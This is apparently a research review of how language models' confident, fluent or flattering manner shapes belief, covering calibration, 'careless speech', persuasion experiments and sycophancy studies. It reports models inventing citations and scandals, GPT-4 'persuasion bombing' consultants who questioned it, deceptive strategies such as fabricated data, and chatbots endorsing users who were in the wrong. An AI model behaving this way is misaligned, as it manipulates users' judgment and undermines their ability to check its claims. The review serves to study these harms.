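A model can make a true statement with more confidence than its record supports. Suppose a chatbot says "certainly" before each of 100 claims about investment funds, and 80 are right. A fact-checker would reject only the 20 false claims, but the "certainly" was unjustified all 100 times. This is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident the model sounds and how often it is right. Nobody can detect it from a single claim.

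Alessa and colleagues gave models real news items, along with versions that reversed the meaning, and asked whether each was true. In one condition the models also had to state whether their confidence was high or low. On news from after its training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct expressed high confidence more than 98% of the time, but it correctly judged 78% of the real items and 37% of the reversed ones. Newer models may be much better calibrated than this small one, but users of any model still have difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, because the tone is the same for both.

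Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, build this confident tone into a new category of harm, "careless speech". To count as careless speech, a text must respond to a request that calls for factual information, and an average user must reasonably take it as true. It must also have at least one of seven faults:

- factual errors or inventions
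- sources that represent a single viewpoint on a topic with several
- correct information that is incomplete or lacks vital context
- no signs of uncertainty
- no references
- references that the model did not base on the works themselves
- inaccurate summaries of the works it cites.

The concept of careless speech can cover requests for advice, since Wachter and colleagues include a question about the best way to cook a steak. It would therefore cover the question about moving $20,000 into the fund. The expert answer would be careless speech because it leaves out the fee and the bad year, and the warm answer leaves them out too. But flattery is not on the list of features that define careless speech, so a chatbot could disclose the fee, cite its sources, admit its doubts and still win the user over with praise without producing any. The concept therefore fits an authoritative manner better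 than an attractive one.

### Harm that builds up

Wachter and colleagues accept that careless speech can give someone a false belief straight away, but they are more concerned about gradual, collective damage. They argue that models favour accounts that appear often in their training data, so minority views and points of dispute become harder to find. People then publish what the models write, and developers train later models on it.

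They draw a comparison with the Scots edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote most of its entries by translating individual words and keeping English sentence structure. The site had few visitors, so his work received little scrutiny, and it gave the false impression that Scots is just English with a different accent. The case shows how poor text can remain in a trusted source. But the entries were wrong, so it is better evidence about misinformation than about answers that are true but slanted.

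The effect of slanted answers can build up even when none of them contains an error. If someone asks a chatbot about their savings forty times in a year, and each answer leans slightly towards shares, they could end up owning far more shares than they would have chosen after one balanced discussion. A fact-checker might pass all forty answers, because none needs to contain a mistake or even a serious omission.

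There is little direct evidence that this happens. Wachter and colleagues say that the long-term harms of careless speech are hard to measure, and Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects.

### Influence without an intending speaker

In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, though Google did not intend to mislead anyone. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) uses this case to argue that errors by AI systems are a distinct form of misinformation. Existing remedies, such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy, are often designed for misinformation from people with beliefs and motives. Shao suggests that people may be less likely to challenge content that has no identifiable author or agenda.

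The missing speaker makes little difference to whether a claim is true, but it matters more to how people protect themselves. People can establish that bees don't power computers without knowing Google's motives. If a salesperson on commission gave the expert answer, most listeners would discount it and ask about fees. A chatbot gives them no such reason for suspicion, even though its training may have biased the answer just as much. The two experiments illustrate the difference. Fisher's team told the chatbots which side to take, whereas Alessa's team only asked for summaries and the tone often changed anyway.

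Someone can still be responsible when nobody intended to mislead. Wachter and colleagues say that models have no intentions, and attribute careless speech to decisions by the companies that provide the models. Shao notes that Air Canada faced legal consequences after its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. That customer could point to a false statement, but one who received only true statements, badly chosen, would have a harder time showing what went wrong.

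### Hallucination, influence and fabricated citations

AI researchers usually use "hallucination" for output that is false or has no basis in the source material. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, widen the term to include ways of influencing the user. Their taxonomy has seven categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Factuality | False, invented or wrongly combined facts |
| Consistency | Output that contradicts itself, the context or the user's instructions |
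| Reference | Invented sources; claims credited to the wrong source |
| Sycophancy | Excessive praise, a flattering slant, a deferential tone |
| Consensus illusion | A narrow view that gives a false impression of agreement |
| Oversimplification | Missing detail that makes a complex issue look simple |
| Prompt sensitivity | Worse answers to badly written questions; too much reassurance for emotional ones |

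Defining hallucination widely enough to include flattery helps to show how much a test of factual accuracy would miss. But it stretches the word a long way, because a true answer in a deferential tone contains nothing made up. A developer who announces fewer hallucinations will also normally mean fewer factual errors, and readers who use the wider definition could wrongly conclude that the model flatters people less.

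The paper's more useful idea is that harmful content can be overlooked because it is "not inaccurate". Users reported that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination, and the reports don't establish any commercial motive. If the programme exists and the link works, a fact-checker has nothing to correct, but the user would still want to know why ChatGPT recommended it.

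Li, Yi and Chen also describe an "accuracy paradox", which is much the same as Weidinger and colleagues' worry that users stop checking a model that is nearly always right. Li, Yi and Chen add that pressure to score well on accuracy can encourage developers to make models sound more fluent and confident, which users mistake for reliability. This part of their argument is largely theoretical, and they still want more accurate models.

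Persuasion and misinformation often overlap in practice, partly because training a model to be more persuasive can make it less accurate. Fabricated citations are the clearest example. A reference to a nonexistent report is false, and it also makes the answer seem to have expert support. If the cited claim is true, someone who checks only the claim will miss the deception.

Some misleading citations are harder to detect than others. ChatGPT falsely included an American law professor in a list of sexual harassers and cited a *Washington Post* report that did not exist. A search of the newspaper's archive could reveal this. When Wachter and colleagues asked Bing why Boris Johnson had been indicted, it invented a scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times* article about Johnson's and Donald Trump's troubles. A reader would have to open the article to find that it did not support the claim.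 The expert answer's citation would pass both checks because the fund's annual report exists and confirms the 9%, which makes the answer more persuasive even though it is just as one-sided.

Invented references may also be getting rarer, at least on settled topics. Shao cites research in which ChatGPT made up only 0.6% of its academic references when asked about science with a broad consensus. As fabrication declines, selective use of real sources will make up a larger share of the problem.

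### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose a law requiring providers of general-purpose models, and of commercial products built on them, to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and draw on more varied and representative sources. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this would require them to disclose training data and limitations, explain how they fine-tune their models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the answers.

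EU law already contains some duties of this kind, but only for particular sectors, such as advertising. Wachter and colleagues found the most promising route to a broader duty in a German ruling that made Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They consider these suggestions strikingly similar to a language model's answers.

One objection to a duty of truth is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects incorrect and disputable statements. Wachter and colleagues agree that the Charter creates no general duty of truth for individuals. They would place the duty on companies instead, which makes it easier to defend. But a company that fears liability may make its model refuse to answer difficult questions. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that refusing to discuss genocide or violence against minorities can erase those events from history.

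Deciding what counts as true is also difficult. The paper acknowledges that removing every half-truth before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, which doesn't exist. Asking for a range of viewpoints is sensible for a dispute in philosophy or history, but less helpful for deciding whether an answer about an investment fund has to mention a year of poor returns.

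They also concede that reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer is careless speech. This ambiguity is tolerable in an academic concept, but it is a serious weakness in a legal duty because a company needs to know in advance what would break the law.

The accuracy paradox suggests a further problem, which is that enforcement might come to focus on plain errors even though the duty also covers incomplete and one-sided answers. A court could establish that a figure is wrong much more easily than it could establish that an omission mattered. Confidence scores would not fix this, because a chatbot could correctly report 99% confidence that the fund has averaged 9% a year without mentioning the fee.

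Duties for specific fields look more workable. Wachter and colleagues note that extending a professional's existing duty to a system is easier to justify when the system does the same job, as with a chatbot that assesses patients. A rule for financial chatbots could similarly require every recommendation to state certain facts, including fees and past losses. A court could enforce that rule without deciding what truth is, but the chatbot could still flatter the customer.

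## How an authoritative manner changes what people believe

When a model writes confident, fluent and detailed text, readers may take those features as signs of expertise, check fewer of the text's claims, and believe more of them. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that readers infer expertise from these features and that they believe more of the text. The evidence that they check less is weaker, partly because some of the main experiments gave participants no way to check.

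### How readers judge a model's confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of its chosen option tends to be higher when that option is right. Users rarely see these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with people's judgments of the models' answers. Participants in the United States read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia.

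The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, a reader might be 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which 18 are right. The gaps are 30 and 5 points, so the average, weighted by the number of answers, is 20 points. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50%.

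Readers did worse than the models' own probabilities on both measures. For discrimination, the probabilities scored 75% to 78% and the readers 59% to 60%. On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately chosen many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated the models' accuracy on this set, so the experiment may exaggerate how much people overrate models in ordinary use.

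In a second experiment, each answer began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence rose and fell with the stated certainty, so they lose a cue they would have used when a model never expresses doubt. Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, but did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of certainty.

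Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its hidden probability. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree, and both gaps narrowed. This is promising, but they re-analysed existing ratings and did not test the change on new readers. The models are also several generations old, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models. The effect of length is likely to last longer, because it depends on how people read explanations.

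Confident wording can also hide how unstable an answer is. *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), a test of AI models on hypotheses from marketing and management journals, warns that running a model again on the same material can often produce the opposite result. Someone who asks only once sees a confident answer and has no reason to suspect that another run might contradict it.

### What happens to checking

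In 2023, the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, reported an experiment in which the firm's consultants worked on a business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who used the model did 23% worse than those who worked without it. The consultants had good professional reasons to check the model's work, but even those whom the researchers had warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output.

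Deferring to the model helped with other tasks, though. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reported that around 90% of participants improved their performance when they used the model for brainstorming, and that they did best when they did not try to edit its output. Consultants therefore needed to know which kind of task they were doing, and they could not tell this from a tone that is equally assured in both.

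Participants in Steyvers's study picked the model's answer to the exam questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People without the relevant knowledge were more likely to be right if they accepted the model's answer.

People may not check a model's claims because they chose not to or because they had no way to do so. Only the first can be an effect of the model's manner. Steyvers and colleagues had to tell participants not to look up the trivia answers, so their experiment could not test whether manner affects checking. The person with $20,000 in savings can open the fund's annual report at any time, but whether an expert tone makes them less likely to open it is largely untested. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a survey in which knowledge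 workers reported putting in less cognitive effort when using generative AI, but such reports cannot show that tone was the reason.

When some of BCG's consultants questioned GPT-4, the model often responded with more rhetoric. The consultants had been asked to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how researchers followed 72 consultants who tried to validate the output, logging 4,339 prompts and classifying the tactics in the replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 are part of that group, as seems likely, about 70% never tried to validate the output.

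The researchers call the pattern "persuasion bombing". When a consultant first asked for clarification, GPT-4 added statistics and analysis to support its original recommendation. When questioned further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of its effort, but did not change its conclusion. If the consultant kept questioning it, GPT-4 combined claims to credibility, logical argument and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the large amount of unrequested data as a tactic that could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

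This is a problem for the usual advice to have a human do the checking. Asking a model to justify a revenue figure feels like checking it, but if the model replies with another table and a tidier calculation, the consultant has more signs of expertise but no independent evidence. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

Downes (2026) objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. A student might equally defend an approach against a professor's criticism. The second objection is more serious, because standing firm is a fault only when the conclusion is wrong. A model that abandoned its conclusion at every challenge would be sycophantic. Classifying the tactics also does not show that they changed anyone's mind. A stronger study would compare how hard a model defends answers known to be right or wrong, and record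 what users decide in each case.

### Confident language in a quiz

Questions with known answers make it easier to see when persuasion misleads. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid participants for correct answers. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader who was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The researchers told the second group that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the partner's input might not be helpful.

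The first study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the AI persuader, with questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. The second used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Model | Working alone | Model argued for the right answer | Model argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
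| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Wrong arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points with Claude and 17.5 with DeepSeek. The two models were tested on partly different questions, so these results don't show that DeepSeek was more misleading. Participants still got more than half the answers right in both cases. Human persuaders, who earned money for success, also lowered accuracy, but by less.

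The researchers analysed the wording of the chats to find out why Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with the humans' 14, and used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. Only "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", reliably explained part of the difference. They accounted for about 1.5 of the roughly 8 percentage points by which people followed Claude more often. Message length may have mattered more, with an estimated contribution of 4.8 to 6.5 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

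These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers did not vary the wording at random. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, so maximizers can't fully explain how persuasive a model is. Hedging words such as "maybe" did not make people less likely to follow the advice. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of "I am not sure" in Steyvers's experiment, but a stray "maybe" in a chat is plausibly much weaker than an explicit warning about the answer. Steyvers's team also controlled the wording, which makes their result better evidence that expressed confidence changes belief.

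An authoritative manner can also become less persuasive quickly. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers did not decline significantly. Participants who remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude 72.6% of the time before that experience and 60.5% afterwards. Liu and colleagues found no comparable drop with human persuaders. Apparent expertise seems to sway readers less once they catch a confident mistake, but they have to know enough to catch it, and someone who follows bad advice about an investment fund may not find out for years.

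### Persuasion through the volume of facts

Most political questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers measure how far opinions move. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 707 positions, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

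The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing people into a non-judgmental exchange of experiences) both moved opinions less than the plain instruction.

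The team also trained models specifically to persuade. The more successful method used a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In their experiments, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

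| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
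| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher among uniformly trained models, uneven among commercial ones |

Personalisation added only about 0.4 points. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o matters most for ordinary assistants, because the researchers did not train either version to persuade. The versions were thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell why the newer version was more persuasive and less accurate. The result fits the concern that training a model to please its raters can also make it more persuasive.

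Most of the changes that increased persuasion also increased the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

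When told to rely on facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. At the accuracy rates in the table, nine or ten of those claims would be inaccurate, instead of about two. In a conversation of average length, a reader would have had around 22 seconds to weigh each claim.

Hackenburg's team found little sign that falsehoods are what makes such conversations persuasive. When they told one large model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The number of inaccurate claims also had no detectable effect on persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A simpler explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model that has to produce more claims runs out of well-supported ones.

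Training on earlier persuasive conversations made models more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same, so the loss of accuracy was not inevitable. But a developer who cared only about persuasion would have no reason to choose that method. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate.

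Other studies link models' persuasiveness to a factual style. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that messages by models were more persuasive when readers thought the author had used facts, logic and a dispassionate voice, while messages by people were more persuasive when they seemed unique and original. Noels and colleagues describe research in which human persuaders did better with stories, while people found AI persuaders more useful when they gave information. Readers may expect a machine to be good with facts, which would make them more inclined to trust its figures before checking them.

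### Fabricated evidence

*Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared invented evidence with true facts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote arguments of about 250 to 300 words on subjects such as lab-grown meat and a ban on petrol cars. Each argument used one of eight deceptive strategies, a combination of three, or only true facts. The 602 participants read ten arguments each, half of which opposed their existing view.

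When the argument opposed the reader's view, two strategies shifted opinions significantly further than true facts did. Information manipulation, which means inventing or cherry-picking data, moved people in the intended direction 69.7% of the time. Uncertainty exploitation, which means keeping a claim vague and challenging the reader to disprove it, succeeded 57.3% of the time. Authority misuse, such as inventing praise from a Nobel laureate, succeeded only 39.7% of the time. The Missouri students were also less impressed by credentials than by strong arguments.

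When participants explained why they had changed their minds, 52.8% said the answer felt like logical reasoning and 34.4% said it felt authoritative. People who knew more about the topic were harder to persuade, as were those who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. General trust in AI made no significant difference, which suggests that an argument can seem expert even to people who are wary of chatbots.

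Some readers were persuaded even though they doubted the figures in the argument. Yeo and colleagues asked ten more people to think aloud as they read. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but found the claim plausible without it. Another strongly opposed the ban on petrol cars and doubted the argument's numbers, but still moved to a neutral position. If this is common, correcting a false figure will leave part of its effect in place. Ten people are too few to show how common it is, and the researchers counted even a one-point move on a seven-point scale as a success.

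### Evidence or the look of evidence

Hackenburg and colleagues take their results as support for theories in which people change their minds because they learn something. Participants' reports of how much they had learned followed the same pattern as the number of claims. But people would probably also feel informed if they were impressed by a stream of facts they could not verify. On that reading, 25 claims together act mostly as a single cue of expertise.

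Yeo's experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Fabricated data persuaded better than real data, but this may be because of what the data claimed rather than how authoritative it looked. Invented figures can be more striking than true ones, and a reader who believes that a policy will cut toxic emissions by over 90% has good reason to change their view more than one who reads a modest estimate.

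In the quiz, Claude eliminated about 41% of the errors people made alone when it argued for the right answer, and about 22% of their correct answers when it argued for the wrong one. It seems to have been more persuasive when it was right, which is some evidence that the substance of an argument matters as well as its manner. But many of the people who resisted the wrong answers may already have known the right ones, in which case the quality of Claude's argument made no difference to them.

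An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the evidence and its appearance independently, much as Petty and colleagues varied arguments and credentials. For the savings decision, researchers could give people one of four recommendations to buy a fund:

| | Plain manner | Expert manner |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | Ten years of returns after fees, compared with similar funds, in everyday words | The same facts in formal prose, with technical terms and firm conclusions |
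| **Weak evidence** | The return from one unusually good year, in everyday words | The same fact in formal prose, with technical terms and firm conclusions |

If people respond to evidence, the strong case should persuade more than the weak one in either manner, and the manner should make little difference. If they respond to the appearance of evidence, the expert manner should make the weak case more persuasive too. A fifth version could add a dozen true but irrelevant facts, such as the year the fund's managers opened each office, to see whether adding facts is persuasive by itself. To test directly whether an expert manner reduces checking, researchers could also let half the participants consult the annual report and record who opens it.

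Experiments on manner must change how a text sounds without changing its evidence, which is difficult. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) treats persuasive language as a matter of style, which can accompany sound or unsound arguments. *Persuasion Index* (2026) scores a text on 15 rhetorical features and is intended partly for validating experimental texts. Researchers could use it to confirm that two versions differ in the intended features, but they would still have to compare the content themselves. Asking a model to change its tone can also change the substance. One of Steyvers's questions asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that it was their velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it wrongly added that the carts might be moving in different directions.

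Some features make an answer look authoritative and also give readers a reason to believe it. A reference does both, because readers could follow it up. Detail does too, if a particular model's detailed answers are more often right. Whether it is irrational to be persuaded by the look of evidence therefore depends on how often the answers people receive are accurate when they have that look. Finding that people are persuaded by it would not be enough to prove that they are being irrational.

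## How an attractive manner changes what people believe

Warmth, praise and agreement can change what people believe, even though they are no evidence that an answer is right. The usual explanation is that a model that seems to be on the user's side looks well-meaning, so people trust it more and question it less. Experiments have found that agreement raises trust and can make people surer of themselves. They give less support to the idea that this trust causes the influence. A friendly tone without agreement has rarely changed people's judgments, and lowering people's trust in a flattering model has not measurably weakened its influence.

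The effect also depends on what the user already thinks. A user who is leaning towards buying a fund becomes surer when the chatbot agrees that leaving cash in the bank is a waste. To persuade a user who would rather keep the money in the bank, the chatbot has to disagree at some point, and its friendliness would have to make that disagreement easier to accept.

### Reinforcing what the user already thinks

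In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example from the paper, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether they were wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

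Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma like this and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or critical chatbot. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed people's ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

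| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Half of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. They often called it "objective" or "fair", and endorsement had a stronger effect on people who saw the source as more objective. Agreement can therefore make a model seem authoritative as well as likeable.

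The experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so the differences combine the effects of both. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one, using a second model to remove validating language. In its three-week trial, people with a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did.

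Much of the effect Cheng's team measured may therefore come from the absence of criticism. This is still a loss for someone who would otherwise have asked a frank friend, but it matters less for someone who would have asked nobody.

People can become too sure of themselves without reasoning badly. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up in twos", and then sees only examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, has some reason to grow more confident, even though the rule may be "any rising numbers". Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave people a rule-discovery task and found that a popular chatbot's default replies, much like these one-sided examples, raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

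*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) extends this argument by simulating perfectly rational users. Some of them became convinced of a falsehood because the chatbot chose its replies to validate their views. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced much less often, but still more often than with a chatbot whose errors were unrelated to their views. The simulation shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it happens to real people.

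### When agreement comes with information

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether chatting with a sycophantic model pushes people with opposite leanings further apart, as it should if agreement mainly hardens their views. The study covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including how to divide money between investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, some of them chatted with a model, and then all of them decided. The model gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

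The chats nevertheless brought the two sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the opposite. When the experimenters told the model to be more sycophantic, the sides converged less, but they did not end up further apart than people who had no chat.

The most likely explanation is that even a slanted set of arguments contains information. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when the model stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. People may also allow for some flattery. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

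This conflicts less with Cheng's results than it seems to, because the studies involved different comparisons and different decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatting with a chatbot to getting no advice, while Cheng's team compared endorsement with criticism. A chatbot that is told only one side of a quarrel has little information beyond what the user has said, so it can add little except approval. In an investment task, it can supply facts the user had not considered. The question about the $20,000 is more like the investment task, but only if the chatbot mentions the fee. Convergence is not always an improvement, because people's choices would also converge if a chatbot nudged everyone into the same fund.

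In discussions of policy, too, the clearest effect of an agreeable model was that fewer people lost confidence in their views. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% for the default version.

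### Moving someone with a friendly tone

There is little sign that an attractive tone alone helps a persuader, though it should be most useful when the listener disagrees. In one of Cheng's experiments, the researchers wrote both the endorsing and the critical replies in two styles, one warm and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality while it asked for charitable donations. These changes affected people's trust and empathy, but not consistently their donations.

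Warmth can even make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK about a flood barrier in a fictional city. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and a chatbot then argued that they had exaggerated those risks. The chatbot had the same arguments for everyone, but its warm version also praised people's questions and used emojis. When the chatbot did not personalise its explanations, warmth reduced its persuasive effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts.

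Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that the emojis may have made the chatbot seem less competent, but they did not test either explanation. Participants also rated the neutral version as fairly warm, so extra warmth may have had little further effect. With each of the four versions of the chatbot, more than half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. The arguments probably caused most of these changes, although the experiment had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

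Claims that human-like personas increase trust need similar care. Developers can make a chatbot seem human through its name, picture and conversational style, and *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) separates these three kinds of cue in its study design. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people trusted automation more after talking to a chatbot than before, and the paper attributes part of the increase to the chatbot's human-like qualities. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the persona from the effect of having a useful conversation.

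### Whether trust carries the influence

If flattery works because people trust the chatbot, making them less trusting should protect them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Legislators have proposed such labels for companion chatbots.

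The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. One possible reason is that people still felt just as understood and cared for.

A simpler explanation is that the warnings were weak. They lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The belief in being right fell by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from zero. The results would have looked much the same if about half of the lost trust had carried over into judgment.

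Cheng's second experiment is better evidence against the trust explanation because it changed trust more. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written the same words, by about half a point for competence and a full point for integrity, but endorsement affected both groups about equally. Failure to notice flattery is also unlikely to be the main problem when the flattery is heavy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of highly and mildly sycophantic chatbots differed by more than two standard deviations. People can evidently recognise flattery, but they may still fail to discount it.

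### Companionship over weeks

In Kelman's model, an attractive source has influence while the relationship is on a person's mind, which implies that regular use should matter more than a single chat. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family.

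They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they spent as much time with other people. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm. The trial shows how a flattering model can become a regular adviser, but not that people came to accept more of its factual claims.

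Other long trials have found less of an effect. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot people used had no significant effect. People who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

### Personalisation

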